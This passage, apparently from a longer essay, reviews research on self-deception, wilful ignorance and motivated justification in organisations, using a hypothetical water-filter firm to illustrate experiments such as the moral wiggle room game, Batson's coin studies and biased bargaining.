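In the ruinous case, a manager with a realistic colleague does better to face the news (0 rather than −1). If her colleague is in denial, she does better to deny it too (−6 rather than −8). She can't stop him from carrying on and losing them both money, so facing the news would mean dreading that loss. Two realists would each end up with 0 and two deniers with −6, but neither denier would gain by becoming a realist alone.

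In the disappointing case, her colleague's denial makes denial less attractive to her, because he carries on working and the truth is therefore less unpleasant for her to face. Denying the news leaves her 5 units better off than realism if he is realistic, but only 4.4 units better off if he is in denial. She denies the news either way, but if hope mattered much less to her, his denial could be enough to keep her realistic.

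The general rule follows from what a manager gains by denying the news:

gain = −c + (1 + s)αL + s[H − L + (1 − α)λL]

Here *c* is the cost of carrying on and *s* is the weight of hope and dread (0.6 in the example). *H* and *L* are what the project is worth to each manager if both carry on, after good news and bad news respectively. α is the share of this that comes from her own work (one half in the example), and λ is 1 if her colleague is realistic and 0 if he is in denial. He affects her gain only through the term s(1 − α)λL, so denial is more attractive to her if he is also in denial when *L* is negative, and if he is realistic when *L* is positive. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, and shows that it also holds for people who partly allow for their own habit of dismissing bad news.

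The principle also implies that, in a firm with a hierarchy, the director's denial spreads to her staff much more readily than theirs spreads to her. If she is wrong about the product, they may lose their jobs, whereas she loses little if they work harder than they should. If forty employees agree with the director, their opinions are therefore not independent.

The people in this model deceive themselves about their own prospects, not about right and wrong, so the model applies to moral justifications only where the same facts bear on both. This is true at the filter firm, because if the water were already clean, customers would be wasting their money and the firm might have to close.

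Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, tested a version of the model in which people avoid information instead of denying it afterwards. They put 465 participants into groups of about 27 and warned them that they might have to listen to distressing screams. Each person could find out immediately whether the screams were coming, or wait. Each person who found out immediately made any screams slightly quieter for the whole group. The researchers told some groups that 20% of people in an earlier session had chosen not to know, and others that 80% had. The share who avoided finding out was 24% in the groups told the lower figure and 33% in the groups told the higher one.

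On average, ignorance was contagious, as Bénabou predicted. But when participants said what they would do for each possible share of avoiders in their group, about 42% always wanted to know and just under 9% never did. Around 40% made their choice depend on that share, and half of these became keener to know as it rose. Some people do seem to catch ignorance from others, but the rest of the group may offset this. The participants were also strangers with no manager to follow, so the experiment does not test whether denial spreads down a hierarchy.

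### How newcomers take up old habits

In 2003 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand published an influential account of how corruption becomes normal in an organisation. They described three processes that reinforce one another: a corrupt practice becomes routine, the people involved develop excuses for it, and newcomers learn both the practice and the excuses. *Business as usual*, a later paper, adds that employees may use these excuses collectively to get rid of regret. Ashforth and Anand observed that corrupt people tend not to think of themselves as corrupt. "They are not intentionally evil and they don't start out to be corrupt," Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*.

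The people who invented the excuses need not have believed them. The filter firm's founders might have made up the story about lead cynically, but someone who joined ten years later would hear it from colleagues she trusted and could repeat it in good faith.

Newcomers can also learn to lie knowingly. Jenkins and Delbridge studied an organisation whose employees accepted lying as an ordinary part of the job, and whose commercial success had depended on it from the start. So even when a practice has become normal, the people who follow it may not be sincere.

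A firm can also end up with a staff who mostly believe its account of itself without changing anybody's mind. Suppose a firm replaces everyone who leaves, hiring equal numbers of people who believe its account and people who doubt it. Each year 10% of the believers leave, but 30% of the doubters do, because they find the work dispiriting. Believers will eventually make up 75% of the staff. These figures are invented, but there are reasons to expect something similar in real firms. Bénabou describes a model by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, who studied bankers' purchases of their own homes before the 2008 crash, suggest that some firms may prefer over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate.

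Selection differs from the other mechanisms because it does not require anybody to reason badly. Each believer at the filter firm might be impartial, and would have worried just as much about lead if she had worked at the water company, but she didn't apply for a job there.

### Official policies and acceptable reasons

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to, then keep those policies separate from daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. The filter firm might set up a scientific advisory board to satisfy regulators, while the marketing team went on writing its leaflets without consulting the board.

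Moore and colleagues argue that the American auditing profession often responded to scandals with changes that made auditors look more independent without making them so. In the 1980s it set up new committees and expanded peer review, but did not pursue firmer standards or a real threat of discipline. A 2002 US law required the partner leading a company's audit to be replaced every five years, but the company could keep the same audit firm.

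Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The advisory board's members may work hard and believe that the firm listens to them, and the marketing team may assume that the board would have complained if anything were wrong. An observer who judged the firm by its written policy would overrate it, even if its employees described that policy honestly.

Organisations also influence which reasons their members give. In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as the words people use when others ask them to explain themselves. People learn which explanations are acceptable in each social setting. They also consider how they could explain an action before they take it, so the available explanations can affect what they decide.

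The filter director will talk about protecting families at a public meeting and about margins in front of investors. Mills's point applies to both speeches. Each is good evidence of what its audience will accept, and weaker evidence of why she does the work. Even the talk of margins may not reveal her motive, since a director who cared only about children's health would still have to talk about margins to get her budget approved.

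### Sincere members and self-serving organisations

Through these mechanisms, a firm could produce a self-serving justification even if all its members were sincere. Suppose the chemist finds high levels of lead in three of 40 samples and reports all 40 results accurately. A marketing writer, who joined because he worries about lead, sincerely thinks those three samples matter most and puts them in the leaflet. A lawyer confirms that every sentence is true. The director reads the leaflet but not the report, and comes to believe that the region has a serious problem. If the firm had made its money from tap water, a different writer would have picked out the other 37 samples, and the lawyer would have approved that leaflet too.

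Evidence that an organisation's members are sincere makes deliberate lying less likely, which matters when deciding whom to blame. But it does not show that the organisation would have said the same thing if its interests had been different. To find that out, an observer would need to look at how the organisation hires and promotes people, who sees which results, and what happens to employees who bring unwelcome news.

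### Whether colleagues correct one another

Organisations can also make people less biased. Someone who reasons alone has only her conscience to check her, whereas the director has colleagues who may not share her interest in a conclusion and may enjoy finding mistakes. Many firms also employ people specifically to raise objections. Any organisation would benefit from employing people like the 42% of Sonderegger and colleagues' participants who always wanted to know the truth.

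Moore and colleagues report that people think in more complex and self-critical ways when they must justify themselves to an audience whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. When they already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to look for reasons to agree with it, and employees usually know what their managers want. Reviewers also need the power to act on their objections. The internal reviewers at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lacked that power, and the firm's leaders overruled them.

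Bénabou's model may explain why such power is hard to secure. Once a group is in denial, its members may all prefer not to hear from a dissenter, even though they would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissent. He thinks this is why organisations appoint devil's advocates and societies pass laws to protect whistle-blowers before any bad news arrives.

There is some evidence that ordinary discussion makes matters worse. Sonderegger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Suvorov and others in which group members were more likely to share good news about their own ability than bad news. The groups became overconfident, and the less able ones made poor investments as a result. In a 2022 experiment by Oprea and Yuksel, people who exchanged beliefs about themselves became more biased. But both experiments were about people's flattering beliefs about themselves, and nobody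 in them had the job of finding mistakes.

Showing that review makes an organisation more accurate would not be enough, because review can also make its claims more one-sided. Suppose the filter firm's drafts contain 40 errors in a year, of which 20 exaggerate the danger from lead and 20 understate it. Reviewers who want to please the sales department might catch 18 of the understatements but only six of the exaggerations. The firm would then publish 16 errors instead of 40, but 14 of the 16 would exaggerate the danger and so help it to sell filters.

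A better test would be to plant equal numbers of both kinds of error in draft leaflets and give the same drafts to two teams of reviewers, one reporting to the head of sales and the other to an outside scientist whose views the team did not know. If both teams caught the two kinds equally often, that would be good evidence that colleagues can correct a self-serving bias even under commercial pressure. If only the team reporting to sales let through more exaggerations than errors of the other kind, the cause would be whom the reviewers answer to. If both teams did, the bias would probably have another cause, such as the kind of people the firm hires.

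## Experiments on excuses for selfish choices

An outsider can't rerun the filter firm's history to find out what the director would have said with no money at stake, but experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale. They pay people to make choices that affect strangers, offer only some of them an excuse for selfishness, and compare what the two groups do. The results have mostly held up in later experiments when people have the excuse before they choose, but research on how people justify themselves after acting has held up much less well.

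### The moral wiggle room game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides how much money both players get and the other (the receiver) has no say. The dictator chose between two options, A and B. The receiver's payoff from each option depended on whether the two players' interests conflicted.

| Option | Dictator gets | Receiver gets if their interests conflict | Receiver gets if their interests agree |
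|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, dictators knew that an extra dollar for themselves would take four dollars from the receiver, a stranger. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of them gave up the dollar by choosing B.

In the hidden-information version, dictators knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not which of two equally likely columns applied to the receiver. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never clicked, and 86% of those dictators chose A. Among the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, a share similar to the baseline.

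Among pairs whose interests conflicted, the share of dictators making the fair choice, B, fell from 74% to 37% when dictators could avoid finding out about the conflict. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and care less about how much the receiver gets. The self-image model was built to explain this behaviour.

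Spiekermann and Arne Weiss developed a more charitable reading. Some dictators may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only from someone who knows that it will help. They would then be following a real norm, though a convenient one. But the dictators chose to remain uncertain. Spiekermann himself argues that people have a duty to look for evidence when it is easy to get and would help them act better, and the dictators could get it by pressing a free button.

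Some dictators may have stayed ignorant simply because clicking the button took effort and made them wait a little longer for their money. People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, and a dictator could stay ignorant by doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by making each dictator open either a folder that showed the receiver's payments or one that left them blank. Dictators also took their money from envelopes in private, so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

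In this version, 53% of dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 78% of dictators chose B in the baseline, compared with 22% when they could avoid knowing. Only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Larson and Capra also asked the receivers to guess why a dictator would open the uninformative folder. One wrote that it was "better to remain in denial" about the effects of one's decisions.

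### How often people avoid knowing

Many researchers have since run versions of the game. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. People acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. This drop is less than half as large as in the original experiment, but the estimate is based on far more people.

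Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Grossman and Hua obtained the rate of ignorance for 14 of the studies that Vu and colleagues had covered, and it ranged from 16% to 73%. In 11 of the 14, more than a third of participants stayed ignorant.

Small differences in screen design explain some of this range. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, ignorance was most common when dictators had to ask to see the receiver's payments, less common when they had to choose between seeing and not seeing them, and least common when the payments would appear unless they declined. In a more recent experiment, he and three colleagues found much less ignorance when participants decided whether to look on one screen and divided the money on the next, rather than doing both on the same screen. However, the same change made almost no difference in the 2014 study. Grossman and Hua say that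 researchers do not yet know why such details matter, and that minor changes in a question's wording have had large effects in pilot studies.

People are more likely to stay ignorant when they are in a hurry and less likely to when looking is cheaper. Asking people about others' beliefs also seems to reduce ignorance, and did so dramatically in Hua's study. But some attempts to make the moral stakes vivid had no effect, including labelling the selfish choice as corruption and using cues meant to arouse empathy. Some studies with Norwegian participants, charitable donations or trust games have found no effect at all.

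An observer therefore can't apply the 40% figure to company directors, because it describes what people do in games where ignorance is usually the default. The effect of defaults may matter more for the filter firm than this average does, because nobody at the firm will learn what is in the local water unless somebody orders a test. A rule requiring the laboratory to send its results to every director each month would reverse the default, even if the directors were no more conscientious than before.

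However, supplying informants might not be enough. Grossman and Hua describe a 2023 experiment by Soraperra and others in which advisers who knew the consequences of each choice competed for clients. Participants who preferred not to know went to advisers who would keep the information from them, so having informed advisers available made little difference. A director who can choose her own consultants is in the same position. She may also gain more from ignorance than peace of mind, since Bartling, Engl and Weber found that it can protect a person from blame.

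### Excuse or inattention

People who stay ignorant usually take the larger payment, and Vu and colleagues argued roughly that this shows they stay ignorant in order to be selfish. But tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that the structure of the game would produce this pattern whatever the reason for the ignorance. If a dictator doesn't know which column applies, the receiver can expect an average of $3 from either option, so by choosing B she would give up a dollar without raising that average. Someone who doesn't click because she is bored or hasn't noticed the button will therefore also tend to choose A.

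Researchers have often measured excuse-seeking by comparing how many people stay ignorant of the consequences of their choice with how many are selfish when they know them. In the original experiment these figures were 44% and 26%, a gap of 18 percentage points. This method assumes that selfish people have no use for the information, so anyone else who avoids it must want an excuse. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, explain that the gap can understate excuse-seeking, because a thoroughly selfish person may avoid the information to feel better about a choice she would make anyway. It can also overstate it, because a generous person may fail to notice the button that reveals the consequences.

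To solve this, Exley and Kessler ran the same game with the dictator's payment going to a third person. The dictator now decides between two strangers and gains nothing from being unfair. She can look at the payments, choose the fair option and think of herself as fair without losing any money. She therefore has no use for an excuse, and any ignorance that remains must have another cause. In experiments with 6,421 people, they again found that some people avoid information to protect their image, but this motive explained less than half as much avoidance as the older method would have suggested. The result also held with payments ten times as large, and among both university students and people recruited online.

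This comparison could understate the role of excuses, because people may pay less attention when none of the money is theirs, and inattention would then be more common in the control game than in the original. It also compares different groups of people, so it can't show whether the people who stay ignorant when their own money is at stake would also stay ignorant when it isn't.

tho Pesch and colleagues addressed the second problem by having 878 people each make several decisions over about ten days. Some decisions divided money between the participant and a charity. Others divided it between two charities, either with a trade-off between fairness and the total amount given or with one option that was plainly better.

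| Who receives the money | Plausible reasons for not looking | Share who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | Wanting an excuse, disliking trade-offs, inattention | 22.5% |
| Two charities, with a trade-off | Disliking trade-offs, inattention | 20.4% |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% |

Simple subtraction understates how much ignorance serves as an excuse. The first two rates are so close that it would attribute only about 9% of the ignorance in the first row to excuses. But some people avoided the information only when the choice was between two charities, and in the totals they cancel out people who avoided it only when their own money was at stake. The first group tended to be unusually generous, and may have disliked having to favour one good cause over another.

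Tracking individuals across situations gives a higher figure. When the participant's own money was at stake, 41% of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who stayed ignorant in no other situation. Another 33% came from people who stayed ignorant every time, which looks like inattention, and 19% from people who did so whenever there was a trade-off. The 41% includes many people who would have kept the money even if they had known the consequences. Counting only people who gave to the charity when they had to see the consequences and kept the money when they could avoid seeing them lowers the share to 21%.

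These numbers are approximate, because participants stayed ignorant less often in later rounds and those who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who remained. Even so, a range of 21% to 41% overlaps with Exley and Kessler's earlier estimate of 19% to 34%, though the methods differed. It is reasonable to think that a substantial minority of the ignorance in this game comes from people who want an excuse.

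Inattention can't explain all of it. Grossman and Hua report that people readily look at the information once ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, even when they have to ask for it. If they had just overlooked the button, they would have kept overlooking it. An excuse is most useful to people who would feel bound to act if they knew. A study by tho Pesch and colleagues found that the people who gave when informed and kept the money otherwise were moderately generous by temperament, while the most generous gave in both situations and the most selfish gave in neither.

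A missing water test is therefore weak evidence of the filter director's motive on its own. It would be stronger evidence if she had promptly ordered tests whenever the results could only help the firm, because a merely inattentive director would have neglected those tests too.

### Convenient norms, small risks and mistakes

People who know all the facts can still find an excuse if they are free to decide what fairness requires. In an experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one of them with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The person with the higher rate then divided the money, and kept 59% on average. Konow then asked the same people to divide money between two strangers whose rates matched those of the first pair. Greed alone does not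 explain this second division, because they had nothing to gain, yet on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally.

Taking a larger share seems to have changed some people's view of what was fair. According to Spiekermann, 39% of the dividers whose choices were consistent with the theory showed the bias. He acknowledges that some may have identified with the stranger who resembled them. If that does not explain their choices, their justification was sincere but motivated, because they applied the convenient rule even when it no longer benefited them.

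People can also persuade themselves that others accept the rule that suits them. Bicchieri and Chavez let one player propose to split $10 equally, to split it $8 to $2 in their own favour, or to toss a coin between those two splits. The coin toss favoured the proposer on average. Among proposers, 81% thought it was fair, compared with 51% of receivers, but proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair. A filter firm would make a similar mistake if it assumed its customers didn't mind being frightened for their own good.

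People can also use uncertainty about whether an act will help as an excuse. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to choose between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. She first found how large a donation each student considered as good as $10 for themselves. She then replaced the certain donation with one that had a 95% chance of reaching the charity.

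The small risk reduced the value students placed on the donation by 8% when they compared it with a certain donation, but by 32% when they compared it with money for themselves. In the second comparison, the risk lowered the value of a $10 donation to about $6.80 for the average student, though the expected donation fell by only 50 cents. Students were also more tolerant of risk to their own payment when the alternative was a donation. They then valued a payment with a 50% chance of being zero at 60% of the certain amount, compared with about 50% when no donation was involved.

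This design answers several objections to the experiments on ignorance. The students always knew the odds, so none could have overlooked a button. A general dislike of risky donations would have affected both comparisons equally. Students who reacted this way to risk were also more likely to avoid information in a version of the moral wiggle room game, which suggests that the same people tend to use both excuses. Exley found a similar pattern in a second study where the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

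Suppose the filter firm discovers that one batch of its filters may be faulty, and the director decides not to recall it because nobody has proved that a recall would prevent any harm. Her standard of proof might be reasonable. But if she sells filters based on mixed evidence about lead and refuses a recall because the evidence about the fault is equally mixed, she is treating uncertainty the way Exley's students did.

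Grossman and Hua describe *Motivated Errors*, a 2024 paper in which Exley and Kessler found that people make self-serving errors in a wide variety of confusing decisions, and so behave selfishly without openly choosing to. If a mistake in a firm's safety calculation saves the firm money, it may still be innocent, but an observer can't conclude that it is just because it was a mistake.

In all of these experiments people may be making excuses to themselves. A German experiment shows people deceiving someone else instead. Ockenfels and Werner had 701 people play a dictator game on the website of the newspaper *Die Welt*, with either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. Among dictators with €3,000, 2.6% gave exactly €500 when the receiver would learn the true amount, and 7.6% did when the receiver would not. Since €500 is only a sixth of €3,000 but would look like a fair half of €1,000, the extra 5%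 were probably pretending to have less than they had. This small minority knew the real amount, so any justification they implied was insincere.

### Batson's coin

Batson used the term "moral hypocrisy" for wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. His experiments on it gave people a fair procedure but let them ignore its result. Each participant had to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person, who did not exist. One task offered the chance of a reward, while the other was dull and offered nothing.

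In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997), the researchers did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 participants took the better task. Only one of the 20 said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do. In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten flippers only about 1% of the time, so some of them must have lost the toss and taken the better task regardless. In the third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to do so when the experimenter's decision gave them the better one.

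Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people might favour themselves and still think well of themselves. They might misperceive what they had done, for instance by deciding after a coin toss that heads meant they got the better task. Or they might see it accurately but avoid comparing it with their standards. The researchers found evidence that the second strategy was important. In one experiment they put a mirror in front of participants to make the comparison harder to avoid, and those who flipped the coin took the better task only half the time, as a fair toss would produce.

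In a later paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested other explanations. They found no support for the idea that people falsified the toss only because social standards of fairness were not on their minds. People who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping. The researchers also found no support for the idea that this was because the first group included honest winners, who had every right to be satisfied.

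The early groups were very small, and a larger replication suggests a lower rate of cheating. Defever's master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (2016), used Batson's own materials with 161 students and recorded them on video. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, about 70% took the better task. If half of them lost the toss and every winner took the better task, about four in ten losers must have taken it too. On the same assumptions, the figure for Batson's ten flippers would be four in five.

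Defever's results did not support two of Batson's other findings. Neither a single mirror nor an array of mirrors made any difference. Defever also found that, among students who took the better task, honest winners of the toss rated the morality of their decision at 7.7 out of 9, compared with 5.1 for those who had lost and 4.3 for those who had never flipped. So honest winners do seem to explain much of the good feeling that Batson had attributed to hypocrisy.

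Defever's students were inconsistent in a simpler way. Of the 161, 63 took the better task without using the coin, but only two said that assigning it to oneself was the most moral method. The coin experiments are good evidence that people like to use a procedure that looks fair, but poor evidence that using it convinces them they acted fairly.

### Justifying oneself afterwards

In the standard test of dissonance theory, a researcher asks students to write an essay defending a policy they oppose. The researcher reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Students who felt free to refuse have a choice to justify, so their opinions should move further towards the position they defended.

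Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Contrary to the central prediction, students who had a choice ended up with much the same opinions as students who had none. However, students who wrote against their own views became more favourable to the policy than students who wrote about something neutral.

The exchange that followed was largely about choice. Critics of the replication questioned whether its instructions had given students any real sense of control. If both groups felt equally free, or equally pressured, the theory would not predict a difference between them. This is a fair point about the theory, but it does little to defend the older evidence. The laboratories had modelled their procedure on a well-known experiment from 1983, and researchers had long used reminders of this kind to create a feeling of choice. If the reminders don't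 work reliably, the experiments that used them are hard to interpret.

The result that did appear can be explained without guilt or self-justification. A student who has to defend a policy may think of good arguments for it that she hadn't considered, or may guess what the researcher hopes to find. At the filter firm, a new copywriter might come to worry about lead just by writing leaflets about it, whether or not he had been free to turn the work down.

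The replication also weakens Kunda's best evidence that motives influence belief, which came from experiments of this kind. The 39 laboratories did not repeat the tranquilliser experiment, but their results cast doubt on the effect that the drug was supposed to eliminate. The replication did not test the different method used in studies where people come to prefer the toaster they chose over the radio they rejected.

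Another theory holds that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In a 2008 paper, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported an experiment in which students earned money by solving number puzzles and could exaggerate how many they had solved. Students who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled ten books. The researchers inferred that a moral reminder makes cheating harder to excuse. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 repetitions of this experiment. In their main analysis of 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People may still limit their cheating to protect their self-image, but this experiment no longer supports that theory.

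Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that people judged an unfair act more leniently when a member of their own group did it, even if the groups were arbitrary. As in Batson's studies, the person acted unfairly by taking the easier of two tasks instead of assigning them at random. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the study online with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups, and ran a second version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither reproduced the original pattern, though they found some favouritism towards people's own group when the groups were arbitrary and some harshness towards the other side when the groups were political. People may well be partial to their own group, but the 2007 study is not a safe basis for saying how or when they excuse its misconduct.

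Moral licensing is the idea that a good deed gives people permission to behave worse afterwards. The filter firm might donate filters to a school and then feel entitled to exaggerate in its next leaflet. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments on licensing, Rotella and colleagues found the effect only when somebody else could observe what participants did.

This is a problem for the view that licensing works through self-image, because a person who has reassured herself that she is good should also feel free to misbehave in private. It fits better with the idea that people use good deeds to justify themselves to others. But the comparison is across experiments, and those with observers may have differed from those without in other ways. If the second explanation is right, the director's donation would help her more in answering critics than in easing her conscience.

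Research on dishonesty has also suffered from fraud. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper that reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. One of its experiments used fabricated data. Journals later retracted several other papers on dishonesty and morality because of problems with their data. A retracted result is not evidence for or against its conclusion.

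### Which findings are firm

The best-established finding is that people behave less generously when they can avoid learning how their choices affect others. Different teams have replicated it many times, with participants from several countries, whether or not experimenters could see the choices. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a different screen layout can change it. It is also well established that inattention and a dislike of trade-offs explain some of the ignorance and that a desire for excuses explains some of the rest, but it is too early to say exactly how much each contributes.

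Exley's result on risk comes from fewer people than these, but it deserves nearly as much confidence because her design ruled out so many other explanations. Konow's finding is more tentative. The coin studies support the claim that people will use a fair procedure and then disregard a result they don't like, but the claim that doing so makes them feel moral should be set aside unless someone reproduces it.

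The evidence that people change their beliefs to feel justified in what they have already done is much weaker than textbooks once suggested. An observer of the filter firm therefore has better reason to ask what its staff chose not to find out than to assume they talked themselves into a belief after the leaflets went to print.

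## Experiments on whether people believe their own justifications

Someone who blames a small risk for a selfish choice may only be making excuses to other people. Experimenters test whether people believe their own justifications by asking for the same judgement in private and paying for accuracy. Suppose the filter director tells a public meeting that 20% of local taps give dangerous amounts of lead. An experimenter then offers her $1,000 for a confidential estimate that comes within two points of the true figure, which a laboratory will measure next week. An estimate of 5% would show that she was exaggerating at the meeting. If she writes 20% again, she probably believes it, because a false answer could lose her the $1,000 without persuading anyone.

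This would show whether the director is sincere, but not whether her job has influenced her, since she may have worried about lead before she took it. Experimenters therefore also assign people to sides at random. If half of a group represent the filter firm, half represent the water company, and everyone reads the same documents, the two halves should give the same private estimates on average. A gap would mean that people believe something they would not have believed on the other side.

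A bias that persists when money is at stake is easier to interpret than one that shrinks. If the director's estimate fell from 20% to 12%, the money might have led her to stop lying or to think harder about a figure she had sincerely believed.

### Taking sides in a dispute

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew this. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

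They then bargained for up to half an hour, with every $10,000 in the lawsuit worth $1 in real money. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, they had to accept the judge's award of $30,560.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had made their guesses. Everyone knew their side by the time the bargaining started, so both groups had the same reasons to bluff, but only the first group had read the testimony with a side to support.

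In a sample of 94, plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions of the award were about $25,500 further apart when they learned their sides first, and their ideas of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart. Pairs who knew their sides from the start also failed to settle more often, although failing cost them both money. They seem to have acted on their inflated predictions, which is better evidence that they believed them than a $1 bonus could provide.

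Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Their results were largely in line with the original, though the effects on people's judgements were about half as large.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public and private statements directly. The experiment put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle, whose price the buyer and seller would then negotiate. The agents first gave public advice about the price. They then valued the company in a confidential report to the experimenter, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of eight professors.

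| What the agents wrote | Average, buyer's agents | Average, seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: the most the buyer should consider paying | $12.6m | $20.0m | $7.4m |
| Public: the least the seller should accept | $9.4m | $16.2m | $6.8m |
| Private: what the company is worth | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m |

If the agents had been exaggerating for their clients, the gap should have been narrower in their private valuations, but it was just as wide. The agents wrote those valuations last, however, so they may have come to believe their public figures only after writing them down.

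Some of the agents received a fixed fee of $9 and gained nothing by favouring their clients. Their private valuations still favoured their clients, and the method of payment made no clear difference. In a further experiment with 112 other people, every agent received a fixed fee, and the private valuations still differed by about $5.2 million. Working for someone seems to be enough to bias a person's judgement. The filter firm's chemist might therefore overrate the danger from lead even if her salary did not depend on sales, and an observer who looked only for bonuses would miss this influence.

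The agents knew that their roles had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents in the first of these two experiments thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25% were right.

Moore and colleagues also gave five hypothetical cases to 139 professional auditors. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", so they were probably on their guard. Their answers show that professionals are susceptible to this influence, but nobody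 paid them for accuracy, so the answers don't show whether they believed what they wrote.

### Higher stakes and opposing arguments

Most participants in these bargaining experiments were doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied practised debaters who badly wanted to win. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random and give teams 15 minutes to prepare. One motion was to regret the introduction of free movement in the European Union. For that debate, the researchers asked how likely it was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.

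The two sides gave the same answers on average before they knew the motions. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought the facts that would help it were more likely to be true, and the gap between them was 7 percentage points. After an hour of debate, the gap was 5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. At the two tournaments where the researchers asked again at the end, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained. The debaters had listened to their opponents, and could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it.

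Debaters also became more confident that their side of the motion would win in other rooms, where their own skill could not help. But their side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate, and only a small one afterwards.

The researchers offered a reward of either €5 or €50 for accuracy. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the smaller reward and 8.1 with the larger. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimate of this drop was too imprecise to rule out chance.

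The tenfold increase is a weaker test than it sounds. Under the payment rule, a debater who gives a statement a probability *r* but really believes it has a probability *p* can expect to win the prize with probability:

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

She does best by reporting what she believes, because the last term is then zero, but a small exaggeration costs her very little. If each side shaded its answers by 3.5 points, that could produce a gap of 7 points while lowering a debater's chance of winning by only 0.035², or about an eighth of a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that is worth about 6 cents, and a loyal debater might accept such a loss to stay in character. Some debaters must have shifted by much more than the average, and they would have lost more. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average cost at about €2 on a €50 prize by comparing the debaters with the tournament's adjudicators,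 though the adjudicators may also have known more about the topics. The gap also lasted to the end of the tournament, when the debaters had moved on to other motions, and this is at least as good a sign as the prize that they believed their answers.

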